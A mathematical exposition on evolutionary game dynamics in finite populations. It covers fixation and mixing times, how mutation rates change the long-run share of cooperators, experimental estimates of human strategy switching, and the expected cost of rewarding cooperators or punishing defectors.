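In some games, a mutant that always earns more than the others takes longer, on average, to spread through the whole population than a mutant with no advantage. Altrock, Gokhale and Traulsen reported this effect in *Stochastic slowdown in evolutionary processes* (2010). In 2012, Altrock and colleagues attributed it to which runs are included in the average.

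Their simplest example is a chain with states 0 to 4 that moves at every step. From states 2 and 3, it is equally likely to go up or down. From state 1, it goes up with probability q. If q = 1/2, a mutant starting in state 1 reaches state 4 with probability 1/4, and the successful runs take 5 steps on average. If q = 1, the mutant always reaches state 4, but takes 9 steps on average. Raising q increases the average without slowing any single move, because more of the runs that fall back to state 1 go on to reach state 4. These runs are slow, and with q = 1/2 most of them end at 0 and are left out of the average.

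In a game, this happens when the mutant's advantage is large at first and shrinks as it spreads, so that u is negative. The 2012 paper studies a lone defector among 19 cooperators. A defector earns 5 against a cooperator and 0 against another defector, while a cooperator earns 1 against a cooperator and −0.1 against a defector. The defector's advantage is about 4.1 when it is alone and about 0.4 when one cooperator is left. Without selection, a successful takeover takes 380 steps on average, 20 in each of the 19 mixed states. With weak selection, the population spends less time in states with few defectors and more in states with many. For β below about 0.07, the later delay outweighs the early gain, and the takeover takes up to 4% longer than without selection. As β becomes very large, the average falls to about 71 steps.

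A 4% delay is small, but in one of the 2010 models, where selection helps the mutants only while they are few, the delay can reach 400%. The range of β that produces a delay shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the greatest relative delay in these models stays about the same. Altrock, Gokhale and Traulsen also found a slowdown in the Wright-Fisher model, so the effect does not depend on the number of mutants changing by one at a time.

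Mutation can also slow successful takeovers. In another of their models, two variants are equally fit and mutation goes only from the old one to the new one. Although this can only help the new variant, its successful takeovers in a population of 20 took longer as the mutation rate rose, with the longest times at a rate near 1/N.

Coexistence games in small populations can be even more complicated. In an example with 30 individuals, Altrock and colleagues found that as β increased, the conditional time first rose, then fell below its value without selection, and finally grew without limit. The claim that stronger selection slows takeovers in coexistence games is therefore safe for large populations but needs checking for small ones.

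### How long the starting point matters

When mutation continues, no takeover is final, and a different time becomes useful. The mixing time is the number of steps until the probabilities of the states are close to their long-run values. The usual measure of the distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

d(t) = ½ Σ_j |P(state j at time t) − π_j|

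This is also the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. The mixing time is the first time at which d(t) is at or below a chosen threshold.

Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, calculated the mixing time for populations of 100 with a threshold of 1/4. Mutants draw a strategy at random, and the mutation rate of 1/101 makes all states equally likely when the strength of selection, β, is 0. They compared a symmetric coexistence game, in which an individual earns 2 against the other strategy and 1 against its own, with a symmetric coordination game, in which these payoffs are reversed.

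Stronger selection shortened the mixing time in the coexistence game and lengthened it in the coordination game, the reverse of its effect on fixation times. In the coexistence game, the long-run distribution is concentrated around an even split. Selection moves the population there from either side, whereas fixation requires the population to move against selection all the way to one end. In the coordination game, selection quickly takes the population near one end, but the long-run distribution has a peak near each end. The influence of the starting state fades only after the population has had enough time to cross from one peak to the other against selection.

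The crossing is slow enough to give a simple formula. If the population starts near one peak, the distance to the long-run distribution soon becomes about ½ exp(−Et), where E is the slowest decay rate. Setting this equal to a threshold ε gives

mixing time ≈ ln(1/(2ε))/E

With ε = 1/4, this is ln 2/E, the time it takes for the starting point's remaining influence to halve. E shrinks exponentially as N grows. But the starting point makes a large difference, because a population that begins at an even split is equally likely to move to either peak, so it can approach the long-run distribution without crossing from one to the other.

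A population can mix quickly and still take a long time to reach one particular state. In the population of three with μ = 0.1 and the bonus, raising β from zero to infinity increases the expected time to go from no cooperators to three from 49 steps to 490. But the slowest-decaying part of the starting state's influence then halves in about 8 steps instead of about 10. Under strong selection, the population soon settles into mostly defecting, wherever it began, and reaches full cooperation only rarely.

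### Switching between two mixtures

Another natural time in coordination games with mutation is the average wait until the population switches from one peak to the other. DeVille and Galiardi (2015) studied this time in *Finite-size effects and switching times for Moran dynamics with mutation*. They used Moran's model with two strategies, each the best reply to itself, as tit for tat and always defecting can be in a repeated game.

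In an infinite population with little mutation, there are two stable mixtures, each consisting mostly of one strategy. A finite population fluctuates around one of them for a long time and then switches. As the mutation rate rises, the mixtures move closer together. What happens next depends on the payoffs:

| Payoffs to A (against A, against B) | Payoffs to B (against A, against B) | Effect of more mutation |
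|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 3, 2 | Only an even split is stable above μ ≈ 0.086 |
| 4, 2 | 1, 4 | The mixture with mostly B disappears at μ ≈ 0.078 |

In the first game, the strategies earn the same when the population is evenly split. In the second, A earns more, and its mixture survives. Simulations with 2,000 individuals also showed a smooth merger in the first game and a sudden disappearance in the second.

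While two stable mixtures exist, the times to switch between them grow exponentially with N. These times generally differ between the two directions, often by a large factor, and the population spends most of its time near the mixture that takes longer to leave. None of this can be derived from the infinite-population equation, in which a population stays forever at whichever stable mixture it reaches first.

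Exponential times are also hard to simulate. DeVille and Galiardi averaged 1,000 runs for each mutation rate at which switching was fast enough to simulate. They compared the results with two approximations that assume a large population size N. The approximations agreed almost perfectly with each other, but this is weak evidence that N is large enough, since both assume it. Near the mutation rate at which the mixtures merge, both differed from the simulated average.

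### What an average leaves out

Ashcroft and colleagues showed how skewed fixation times can be. They also found that the median fixation time, by which half of all runs have finished, is connected with mixing in a way that the mean is not.

When mutation is very rare, a population that starts as a mixture approaches its long-run distribution in two stages. It first becomes uniform, almost as if there were no mutation, and the chance of reaching each uniform state depends on the initial mixture. Then, over a much longer period, occasional mutants take over and the influence of the initial mixture disappears.

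During the first stage, the distance to the long-run distribution equals the probability that the population is not yet uniform, as long as neither uniform state is more likely than in the long run. With a threshold of 1/2, the mixing time is then the median unconditional fixation time. This equality held in a coordination game with 100 individuals, 35 of them mutants at the start, and a mutation rate of 0.00001. It did not hold in a prisoner's dilemma that began with an even split, because the long-run probability of one uniform state was so small that the state's current probability exceeded it early, when the distance was still about 0.65.

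In a symmetric coordination game, each uniform state has a long-run share of about one half. Even if the first stage always ends in the same uniform state, the distance at that point is only about 1/2. A threshold of 1/2 can therefore leave out the slow second stage entirely, whereas a threshold of 1/4 may include it.

### Waiting for full cooperation

We can now vary both selection and mutation in the population of three. With the bonus, the expected number of steps from no cooperators to all cooperators is:

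| μ | β = 0 | β = ln 2 | β infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49 | 80 | 490 |
| 0.01 | 323 | 713 | 241,900 |
| 0.001 | 3,024 | 7,013 | about 224 million |

Selection favours defectors here, so the wait grows with β in every row. Once μ is small enough, making it ten times smaller makes the wait about ten times longer at a finite β, but a thousand times longer at infinite β.

At finite β, a single mutant can take over the population. When mutation is rare, the wait is therefore close to 1/(μρ_C), which is 3/μ for β = 0 and 7/μ for β = ln 2.

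At infinite β, nobody copies a cooperator, so every increase in the count requires a mutation. When there is one cooperator, the chance that the count rises before it falls is about 3μ. With two, it is about 3μ/2. A new cooperator therefore leads to full cooperation with probability of about 9μ²/2, and since such cooperators appear at rate μ, the wait is about

1/(μ × 9μ²/2) = 2/(9μ³)

At μ = 0.01 and infinite β, a single long wait of random length accounts for nearly all of the 241,900 expected steps. About half of runs finish within 168,000 steps, and one in twenty takes more than 725,000.

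### Which limit comes first

A large but finite β can resemble either case. With β = 10, a defector who compares itself with a cooperator copies it with probability about 0.000045. When there is one cooperator and μ = 0.01, almost every increase in the number of cooperators comes from mutation, and the wait is close to the value for infinite β. Copying becomes the main route only when μ is well below about 0.000015, and the wait then grows like 1/μ, with a constant of about 485 million. "Rare mutation" therefore has to mean rare compared with copying a worse strategy, which requires a very small μ under strong selection.

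In the donation game, the predicted population nearly always defects, whichever limit is taken first. In other games, the order can change the prediction. Suppose that, in a population of three, cooperators earn 5 less than defectors when there is one cooperator and 1 more when there are two. If β goes to infinity first, only the signs of these differences matter. Each uniform population withstands one mutant but not two, and the population spends equal time in full cooperation and full defection at any mutation rate. If μ goes to zero first, the ratio of time in full cooperation to time in full defection is exp(−4β). This ratio goes to zero as β grows, so the prediction is defection.

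Sandholm (2012), in *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents*, discusses which of Fudenberg and Imhof's two limits to take first, rare mutation or large population. The prediction depends on this order. Sandholm advises asking whether the rarity of mistakes or the size of the population drives the outcome. He cites the economists Binmore and Samuelson, who think that people experiment and err too often for mistakes to count as vanishingly rare, so taking the large-population limit first usually suits economics better. Genetic mutations may well be rare enough to justify taking the rare-mutation limit first.

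For the Fermi rule, the difference between the two orders comes down to one function. If x is the share of cooperators and Δ(x) their payoff difference in a large population, let

J(x) = β × ∫₀ˣ Δ(y) dy

If the population size goes to infinity before the mutation rate goes to zero, the long-run distribution concentrates where J is highest, which in the snowdrift game is a mixture of the two strategies. If the mutation rate goes to zero first, the distribution is left with only the two states where everyone uses the same strategy, and the sign of J(1) determines which one is selected.

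Sandholm also shows how this disagreement can disappear. If each strategy has at least one committed player who never switches, there is always somebody to copy, so no strategy can be lost. For games with two strategies, both orders of limits then give the large-population prediction, as does a model without mutation. Real populations may well include such players, since not everybody reconsiders minor choices.

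## 2009 to 2026: how the mutation rate changes the long-run number of cooperators

When two strategies compete in a two-player game, the mutation rate affects how common each one is in the long run, but usually not which one is more common. In the population of three (b = 2, c = 1, β = ln 2), cooperators have the following long-run shares:

| μ | No bonus | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 2 | Bonus of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
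| Limit as μ goes to 0 | 5.9% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.01 | 8.9% | 22.8% | 50% | 77.2% |
| 0.1 | 26.5% | 36.1% | 50% | 63.9% |
| 0.3 | 40.4% | 44.6% | 50% | 55.4% |

For the bonus of 1, the product formula for π gives the whole column at once:

share = (2 + 59μ + 263μ²)/(10 + 142μ + 496μ²)

Mutation moves the long-run share of cooperators towards one half. It raises the share while defectors earn more and lowers it once the bonus makes cooperation the better strategy. Mutation also makes the bonus less effective. The first unit of bonus raises cooperation by 14 percentage points when mutation is very rare, but by only 4 points at μ = 0.3.

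### Which strategy is more common

The 50% column is a case of a general result by Antal and colleagues. Let A earn a against A and b against B, and let B earn c against A and d against B. (In this condition the letters b and c are entries in a payoff table, not the benefit and cost of cooperation.) In the long run, A is more common than B exactly when

a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2)

The same condition holds for any selection strength β above 0 and any mutation rate μ between 0 and 1, provided that mutation is equally frequent in both directions.

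The proof compares mirror-image states, one with j A players and the other with N − j. Adding their payoff differences gives

Δ_j + Δ_(N−j) = [a(N − 2) + bN − cN − d(N − 2)]/(N − 1)

The right-hand side, which we call S, is the same for every j. We have to show that A is more common exactly when S is positive.

Suppose first that S = 0, so that Δ_(N−j) = −Δ_j. Then

T_(N−j)⁻ = ((N − j)/N) × [μ + (1 − μ) × (j/N) / (1 + exp(−βΔ_j))] = T_j⁺

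Swapping the names of the two strategies therefore leaves the chain unchanged. Its stationary distribution is then symmetric, with π_j = π_(N−j), so each strategy has an average share of one half.

Suppose S is positive. Subtracting S/2 from every A player's payoff would lower every Δ_j by S/2 and return us to the symmetric case. Adding S/2 back raises every Δ_j, so in each mixed state B players copy A more often and A players copy B less often. All the ratios π_(j+1)/π_j = T_j⁺/T_(j+1)⁻ therefore increase, which shifts the distribution towards higher counts and raises the average above N/2. When S is negative, the same argument applies with the strategies exchanged.

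The argument also shows that a bonus of −S/2 makes the two strategies equally common, whatever μ and β are. In the donation game this bonus is c + b/(N − 1), where b is the benefit and c is the cost. Without incentives, the long-run share of cooperators is therefore below half whenever β > 0 and μ < 1. When μ = 1 nobody copies, and the share is exactly half.

The ranking does not depend on μ, even though mutation determines where the population spends its time. When mutation is rare, the ranking depends on the sum of the payoff differences over all mixed states, which is (N − 1)S/2. When mutation is very frequent, the population stays near an even split, where the payoff difference is S/2, which has the same sign as that sum.

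Population size does matter. Antal and colleagues give this example:

| | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 |
| B | 11 | 1 |

The condition reduces to N > 18, so A is more common in populations larger than 18, B is more common in smaller ones, and they are equally common at N = 18. As in Taylor and colleagues' example, each B player meets one more A player than each A player does. In an evenly split population of ten, each B player therefore earns a total of 59, and each A player earns 55. In an evenly split population of 100, the extra A partner makes little difference, and each A player earns 640, compared with 599 for each B player. If individuals also played against themselves, the condition would be a + b > c + d, and A would be more common at any population size.

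### Where the condition fails

The proof requires payoffs from different partners to add up, which makes Δ_j change by the same amount with each additional A player. It also requires that the two strategies differ in their transition probabilities only through Δ_j.

Moran's process with linear fitness fails the second requirement, because reproduction depends on the ratio of the two fitnesses, and the same payoff difference gives different ratios at different payoff levels. In the earlier coordination game, with payoffs of 16 and 8 for A and 1 and 24 for B, the condition favours B for N = 100, yet with fitness equal to payoff and rare mutation the population nearly always plays A. Under weak selection the ratio is close to 1 + wΔ_j, and the condition holds again. With exponential fitness the condition holds at any strength of selection.

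The first requirement fails in many games with more than two players. In one such game with four individuals, cooperators earn 4 less than defectors when there is one cooperator, 3 more when there are two, and the same when there are three. With the Fermi rule and β = ln 2, cooperators make up an average of 33% of the population in the rare-mutation limit and 53% at μ = 0.1. The mutation rate changes which strategy is more common because frequent mutation keeps the population near an even split, the only state in which cooperators earn more than defectors.

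Even where the condition holds, its effect may take a very long time to appear. Antal and colleagues note that when selection is strong and mutation is rare, a population playing a coordination game stays near one equilibrium for so long that an observer may never see a representative sample.

### How rare is rare enough?

Fudenberg and Imhof's theorem gives the long-run shares in the limit of very rare mutation. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (Veller and Hayward, 2018) extended the approach to games in which each role, such as sender or receiver, has its own population. Two populations of 20 with four strategies each have about three million joint states, but only 16 in which both populations are uniform.

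Fixation times show when the approximation is good. A uniform population waits 1/μ steps on average for a mutant. If the population then stays mixed for t steps on average, it is mixed for a share of time of about

μt/(1 + μt)

so μ has to be much smaller than 1/t. In the population of three with a bonus of 1, t is about 8, and at μ = 0.01 the population is mixed about 7% of the time.

In a large population, t is roughly 2N ln N without selection, and its order of magnitude is no greater when one strategy dominates or in coordination games. In coexistence games, however, it grows exponentially with N. These times explain the two thresholds that Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2012) derived in *How small are small mutation rates?*:

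| Game | Mutation rate below | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence (necessary) | exp(−N)/√N | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| All others (sufficient) | 1/(N ln N) | 0.017 | 0.0022 |

Antal and colleagues had required a mutation rate far below 1/N². That is the right order of magnitude if every mutant must have time to take over the population by neutral drift, but most mutants disappear much sooner.

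The thresholds are best read as showing how the required mutation rate shrinks as the population grows, not as exact cutoffs. For 100 individuals, 1/(N ln N) is about 0.0022. Without selection, both strategies are present 86% of the time at that mutation rate and 20% of the time at a tenth of it. For three individuals, 1/(N ln N) is 0.30, and at μ = 0.3 cooperation's share is 44.6%, compared with 20% in the limit of rare mutation.

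How rare mutations must be for the rare-mutation limit to be accurate also depends on the strength of selection. In the earlier three-player game, cooperators earn 5 less than defectors when there is one cooperator and 1 more when there are two. With β = 10, the population spends almost all its time in full defection in the rare-mutation limit, but at μ = 0.001 it spends almost as much time in full cooperation as in full defection. In coexistence games, too, the limit holds at higher mutation rates when selection is weaker. In the symmetric game where an individual earns 2 against the other strategy and 1 against its own, the time spent at the mixture grows roughly like exp(βN/4), so at small β it is far shorter than exp(N).

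The relative error can also be large when the absolute error is small. If cooperators always earn one unit less in a population of 20 and β = ln 2, the small-mutation limit gives them a share of about two in a million. At μ = 0.001 their share is about 0.3%, more than a thousand times as much, and nearly all of them are recent mutants or their first few imitators. This difference matters for counting cooperators, but not for determining whether the population mostly defects.

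### How often people switch at random

We can compare these thresholds with an estimate of people's mutation rates. In *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009) considered rates above 10% reasonable. Their paper is theoretical, and they based the estimate on indirect evidence that about 20% of players cooperate in public goods games without punishment, even though defection pays more.

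A laboratory experiment provided a more direct estimate. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) had 400 first-semester biology students at three German universities play a prisoner's dilemma for money. The students played in 25 groups of 16, each on a virtual four-by-four grid with its edges joined, so that everybody had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, a player chose one action for all four neighbours and then saw their choices and payoffs. The neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups and changed every round in the other ten. The payoffs were those of a donation game with a benefit of €0.30 and a cost of €0.10, plus €0.10 for each player in every encounter.

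Players whose neighbours all chose the same action as they did had no one to imitate if they switched. Among such players in the groups with fixed neighbours, cooperators switched in 28% of 45 cases (standard error 7 percentage points) and defectors in 25% of 1,400 cases (standard error 1 percentage point). These frequencies correspond to a μ of about 0.25 in the model used here, where a mutant always switches, and to a mutation rate of about 0.5 in a model where mutants draw one of two strategies at random. Both rates are far above 1/(N ln N), which is 0.023 for groups of 16.

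Players were also more likely to switch the higher the payoff of their most successful neighbour with the other strategy, and a fitted Fermi curve gave β = 1.20 ± 0.25. Defectors were less likely to switch than cooperators in a comparable position.

Some of this switching may not be random. As Traulsen and colleagues acknowledge, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators may defect because defecting earns the most, or because the neighbours seem likely to defect soon. The share of all choices that differed from what copying the most successful neighbour would have produced started at 38% and fell by about 4% per round, which implies roughly 15% by the end of the game.

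*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012), a later analysis of the same 400 players, compared the two types of group. Switching without a role model declined in both but remained substantial, with no significant difference between them. The analysis also raised doubts about how much players had imitated each other. Around 75% of choices matched the most successful neighbour's action, but that action was nearly always defection, so anyone who defected for any reason looked like an imitator. When the researchers shuffled the neighbourhoods 10,000 times, they found almost as much apparent imitation as in the real data, though the small difference was statistically significant.

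Grujić and colleagues also found that players who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated, while players who had just defected were less likely to cooperate in that situation. Defectors were thus most likely to try cooperation when surrounded by other defectors. The 25% comes from that case, so it probably overstates how often defectors switch at random elsewhere.

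*Does human imitate successful behaviors immediately?* reports another experiment, in which people switched to a successful strategy about as often as they moved to the same strategy by mutation. Mutation rates also differed significantly between target strategies. Unequal rates would break the symmetry that the abundance condition depends on. The 28% and 25% from the 2010 experiment are too close, given their errors, to show such a difference.

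High mutation rates do not explain every experiment. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* simulates a game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects. The simulations matched people's behaviour less well at a mutation rate of 0.1 than at lower rates, and the paper concludes that this much noise cannot adequately explain that behaviour in its model. The evidence for frequent switching in the prisoner's dilemma is good, but a single value of μ seems unlikely to fit all games and all stages of learning.

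### More strategies, more ways to change the ranking

In 2013, Wu and colleagues warned against the common practice of extending results derived for weak selection and rare mutation to other conditions. They kept mutation rare and varied the strength of selection, β. In two-player games with two strategies, the ranking of the strategies was the same at every β under any imitation rule. In a three-player game, the ranking stayed the same under the Fermi rule but changed with β under another, very similar-looking S-shaped rule.

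The Fermi rule is special because the ratio of the two fixation probabilities is exp(β × the sum of the Δ_j), and the sign of that sum does not depend on β. Changing β therefore cannot change the ranking of the two strategies while mutation is rare, but the game with four individuals shows that it can when mutation is more frequent.

With three strategies, the ranking can change as the selection intensity β increases, even under the Fermi rule. Wu and colleagues drew the payoffs of two-player games with three strategies at random, and the ranking changed at least once in about a quarter of the games. Changes were more likely with more strategies. Checking only very weak and very strong selection can miss changes, because some games have the same ranking at both extremes but a different one in between.

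Adding a third strategy can also make the mutation rate determine which strategy is most common. In the 2009 model by Traulsen and colleagues, 100 individuals play a public goods game in groups of five and always copy whoever has the higher payoff. With only cooperators and defectors, defectors were more common at every mutation rate. The researchers then added punishers, who contribute to the common pot and also give up 0.3 of their own payoff to fine a defector 1. Defectors were still the most common type when mutation was rare, but from a rate of about 0.2 ordinary cooperators were. Mutation kept supplying a few punishers, whose fines made defection unattractive, and ordinary cooperators benefited without having to punish anyone.

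Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, found a related effect without punishment. In their model, individuals play the donation game repeatedly with the same partner. Each strategy specifies the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and after the partner defected. Earlier work with rare mutation had found high cooperation only when the benefit was more than twice the cost. In simulations with 100 individuals, mutation rates between 0.01 and 0.03 produced a lot of cooperation even when the benefit was only slightly larger than the cost.

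When every update is random, the cooperation rate is 50%. As mutation becomes rarer, cooperation first falls almost to zero, then jumps to nearly 100% at a mutation rate of around 0.1, and drops towards zero again at around 0.0001.

Three strategies are enough to reproduce this: always defect, always cooperate, and generous tit for tat, which answers cooperation with cooperation and occasionally forgives a defection. When mutation is rare, unconditional cooperators can spread by chance through a population of generous players, because the two do equally well as long as nobody defects. Defectors can then invade. More frequent mutation keeps a few defectors in the population. Generous players then earn more than unconditional cooperators, whom the defectors exploit, so the population can still resist invasion. More frequent mutation also helps generous players begin to spread in a population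 of defectors, because several generous players are more likely to be present at once.

In an example where the cost is 70% of the benefit, about 90% of actions are cooperative at mutation rates between 0.025 and 0.06. Below 0.004, practically everybody always defects. If only defectors and generous players exist, the fall and the rise in cooperation both disappear. If a second copy of the always-defect strategy replaces the always-cooperate strategy, cooperation stays high at all sufficiently low mutation rates. Unconditional cooperators therefore cause the loss of cooperation when mutation is rare.

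These results are consistent with the one-half limit for the plain donation game, because repetition lets players respond to defection, so a conditional cooperator can earn more than a defector. Tkadlec and colleagues also point out that the mutation rates estimated in experiments are far above the range where the rare-mutation approximation works. For repeated games, the approximation may therefore predict defection in populations that would mostly cooperate.

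### Populations whose members differ

The models so far give everyone the same payoff table. Foster and colleagues allow each individual to have a different one, for example because some can contribute more than others. They assume that mutation favours neither strategy and that individuals update by copying according to payoff, as in the Fermi rule or Moran's process. They prove that if every defector earns more than every cooperator in each mixed state, the long-run share of cooperators is at most one half.

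The proof compares the population with one in which all payoffs are equal. Equalizing payoffs in any mixed state means raising every cooperator's payoff to that of the poorest defector and lowering every other defector's payoff to the same level. This makes cooperators more likely to be copied, so it can only increase cooperation. With equal payoffs, the two strategies are interchangeable, so each has a long-run average share of one half. Starting the equal-payoff process with more cooperators also never makes cooperation less likely later. The original population therefore never has more cooperators on average than the equal-payoff population.

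Antal and colleagues' condition gives the exact point where the ranking changes, but only for identical individuals in two-player games. The newer result covers unequal individuals and larger groups, but it gives only an upper limit and applies only when defectors are ahead everywhere.

The limit applies even when cooperating is in each individual's own interest. Suppose three people can each pay 1 into a pot that grows by a factor of 4.5 before they share it equally. Each contribution returns 1.5 to the person who makes it, so contributing earns them a net 0.5, whatever the others do. But everyone receives the same share, so those who don't contribute always end up 1 ahead of those who do. Under the Fermi rule, this game gives the same chain as the donation game with a bonus of 1. With β = ln 2, 20% contribute in the rare-mutation limit and 36.1% at μ = 0.1.

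The contributors' share can exceed one half when individuals consider their own alternatives instead of copying others. In introspection dynamics, the focal individual compares its present payoff with what it would earn by switching, and applies the Fermi formula to the difference. In the same example with μ = 0.1, contributors then have a share of 57%. Foster and colleagues found that the share can also exceed one half under such rules in public goods games with unequal contributions. Under copying rules, more mutation only brings the share closer to one half from below.

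### Mutation that fades

If people experiment less as they gain experience, μ falls over time, so there is no ordinary stationary distribution. The theorem by Benaïm and colleagues also covers this case. How slowly mutation must fade depends on an energy barrier, which measures how many rare events it takes to move the population from one long-lasting state to another.

In the population of three with finite β, one mutation is enough to leave either uniform state, and the barrier is 1. If the mutation rate in step n falls in proportion to n^(−A), the theorem guarantees the usual shares for any A below 1/2. With the bonus of 1, cooperation's share of all past time then approaches 20%.

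Convergence is slow. The population stays away from its limit if mutation fades too slowly, and there are few switches to average over if it fades too fast. The theorem's best guaranteed rate is at A = 1/4, where the expected error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors. Reducing the bound to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many steps.

If A is above 1, the expected number of mutations over all time is finite, so the population eventually stops mutating and stays uniform forever. Whether everybody cooperates or everybody defects depends on chance and the starting point. The theorem gives no guarantee if A is between 1/2 and 1.

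The decline in the 2010 experiment was exponential, which is faster than any power of n. If it continued indefinitely, each player would make only about ten choices that imitation could not explain, counting from the first round, and the group would then be stuck. Twenty-five rounds are too few to tell whether it would continue. *Stable leaders pave the way for cooperation under time-dependent exploration rates* raises the possibility that outside shocks can make people experiment more again.

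## 2018 to 2021: the expected cost of rewarding cooperators or punishing defectors

The size of the bonus in the running example has so far been arbitrary. In *Cost-effective external interference for promoting the evolution of cooperation*, Han and Tran-Thanh (2018) asked how large it should be if an outside institution wants a certain level of cooperation at the lowest expected cost. Such an institution might be the United Nations, which might give money to political parties that behave in a preferred way, or a wildlife organisation managing an ecosystem from outside. Han, Tran-Thanh and Jennings (2015) had posed the same problem in a short paper, *The Cost of Interference in Evolving Multiagent Systems*.

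Three years after Han and Tran-Thanh's work, *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (Duong and Han, 2021) solved the problem exactly for the simplest policy, rewarding every cooperator or punishing every defector. Earlier work had solved it for infinite populations in which chance plays no part. In those populations, an institution can stop spending for good once the defectors have gone, but in a finite population with mutation, defectors reappear and the institution has to pay again.

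### The least incentive

Without any incentive, the payoff difference is δ, which equals −(c + b/(N − 1)) in the donation game. A reward of θ for each cooperator, or a fine of θ for each defector, changes the difference to Δ = δ + θ. Duong and Han assume that the institution spends θ to change one individual's payoff by θ.

The target is the long-run share of cooperation when mutation is rare, so we need the two fixation probabilities. Let

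u = exp(β(δ + θ))

Under the Fermi rule without mutation, T_j⁺/T_j⁻ = u in every mixed state. Putting this into the general formula for a lone mutant gives

ρ_C = 1/(1 + 1/u + 1/u² + ⋯ + 1/u^(N−1))

ρ_D = 1/(1 + u + u² + ⋯ + u^(N−1))

Multiplying the top and bottom of the first fraction by u^(N−1) gives it the same denominator as the second, so

ρ_C/ρ_D = u^(N−1) = exp(β(N − 1)(δ + θ))

The share of cooperation, ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D), is at least ω when ρ_C/ρ_D is at least ω/(1 − ω), and taking logarithms gives the least incentive that achieves this:

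θ_0 = ln(ω/(1 − ω))/((N − 1)β) − δ

For the population to spend half its time in full cooperation, θ must always equal −δ, the incentive that makes the two strategies equally profitable. The first term raises θ above −δ for a higher share of time and lowers it below −δ for a lower share. In the population of three with b = 2, c = 1 and β = ln 2, the smallest incentive needed is 1 for a share of 20%, 2 for 50% and 3 for 80%. In a population of 100 with the same b, c and β, raising θ from 0.95 to 1.09 increases the share from 1% to 99%.

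The fixation formulas printed in Han and Tran-Thanh and in Duong and Han have the wrong signs. With θ = 1 in the population of three, they give a fixation probability of 4/7 for a lone cooperator and 1/7 for a lone defector, which are the correct values swapped. The final ratio and θ_0 are still correct. For ω above one half, the formula shows that θ_0 decreases as β increases, because stronger selection increases the effect of a small payoff advantage. Duong and Han write that θ_0 increases.

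Han and Tran-Thanh derived a more general condition that covers any two-player prisoner's dilemma and bonuses that can vary with the number of cooperators. If each cooperator receives θ_j/j when there are j of them, only the sum of these individual bonuses over all mixed states affects the long-run share of cooperation. In one of their examples, with 100 individuals and donation-game payoffs with b = 2 and c = 1, the sum has to reach 101 for that share to be 50%. A bonus of 1 in each of the 99 mixed states adds up to only 99, which gives a share of 45% when β = 0.1.

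But policies with the same sum can have very different costs. In their simulations, stopping the bonus once there were many cooperators often cost less than always paying everyone.

### The cost of an episode

The cost formula covers the period from the appearance of a single mutant until the population is uniform again, with no further mutation. The mutant is a cooperator or a defector with equal probability. In each step with j cooperators, the institution pays jθ if it rewards cooperators and (N − j)θ if it punishes defectors.

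We can find the expected total from the fundamental matrix, as before, but there is a shorter way that also explains the result. Divide the episode into stays, each lasting from the arrival in a state until the next change. From a mixed state j, the count changes with probability

T_j⁺ + T_j⁻ = j(N − j)/N²

in each step, because the two Fermi probabilities add up to 1. A stay therefore lasts N²/(j(N − j)) steps on average, whatever the payoffs are. Multiplying by the cost per step gives the average cost of one stay:

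- N²θ/(N − j) for reward
- N²θ/j for punishment

Under reward, a stay with one remaining defector is the most expensive, costing N²θ, or N − 1 times as much as a stay with one cooperator. Punishment swaps these two costs, so a stay with one cooperator becomes the most expensive.

It remains to count the stays. Let v_j be the expected number of stays in state j over two episodes, one beginning with a lone cooperator and one with a lone defector. When the count changes, it goes up with probability u/(1 + u) and down with probability 1/(1 + u). Apart from the two starts, each stay in j begins with a move from j − 1 or j + 1, so

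v_j = v_(j−1) × u/(1 + u) + v_(j+1) × 1/(1 + u)

A constant satisfies this equation, and so does u^j. The solution must be a combination of the two, and the starts in states 1 and N − 1 determine which one. With S_k = 1 + u + ⋯ + u^(k−1), it is

v_j = (1 + u)(S_(N−1) + u^(j−1))/S_N

Duong and Han obtain the same numbers by inverting a tridiagonal matrix. Multiplying each v_j by the cost of a stay, adding over the states and halving the sum gives the expected cost of an episode with reward:

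E_r = (N²θ/2) × ((1 + u)/S_N) × [H × S_(N−1) + Σ u^(j−1)/(N − j)]

Here H = 1 + 1/2 + ⋯ + 1/(N − 1), and j runs from 1 to N − 1. In the expected cost of punishment, E_p, the last fraction is u^(j−1)/j instead.

In the population of three with θ = 1 and β = ln 2, u is 1/2. Two episodes contain, on average, 15/7 stays with one cooperator and 12/7 stays with two. Under reward, these stays cost 4.5 and 9 each, respectively, so the average cost per episode is 351/28, or about 12.54. The corresponding figure with a mutation rate of 0.1 was 10.8.

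### Weak and strong selection

At β = 0, u = 1 and every v_j is 2, so an average episode contains one stay in each mixed state. The cost is

E_r = E_p = N²θH

For the population of three with θ = 1, this is 9 × 1.5 = 13.5.

At infinite β, the count moves in one direction only, unless θ is exactly −δ. If θ is below −δ, a lone cooperator disappears at the first change, while a lone defector takes over by passing through each mixed state once. Two episodes then contain two stays in state 1 and one in every other mixed state. If θ is above −δ, they contain two stays in state N − 1 and one in each of the others. The limits are:

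| Incentive | Reward | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| θ below −δ | (N²θ/2)(H + 1/(N − 1)) | (N²θ/2)(H + 1) |
| θ equal to −δ | N²θH | N²θH |
| θ above −δ | (N²θ/2)(H + 1) | (N²θ/2)(H + 1/(N − 1)) |

With θ = 1, rewarding cooperators in the population of three costs (9/2)(1.5 + 0.5) = 9. For comparison, here are three incentives at three strengths of selection:

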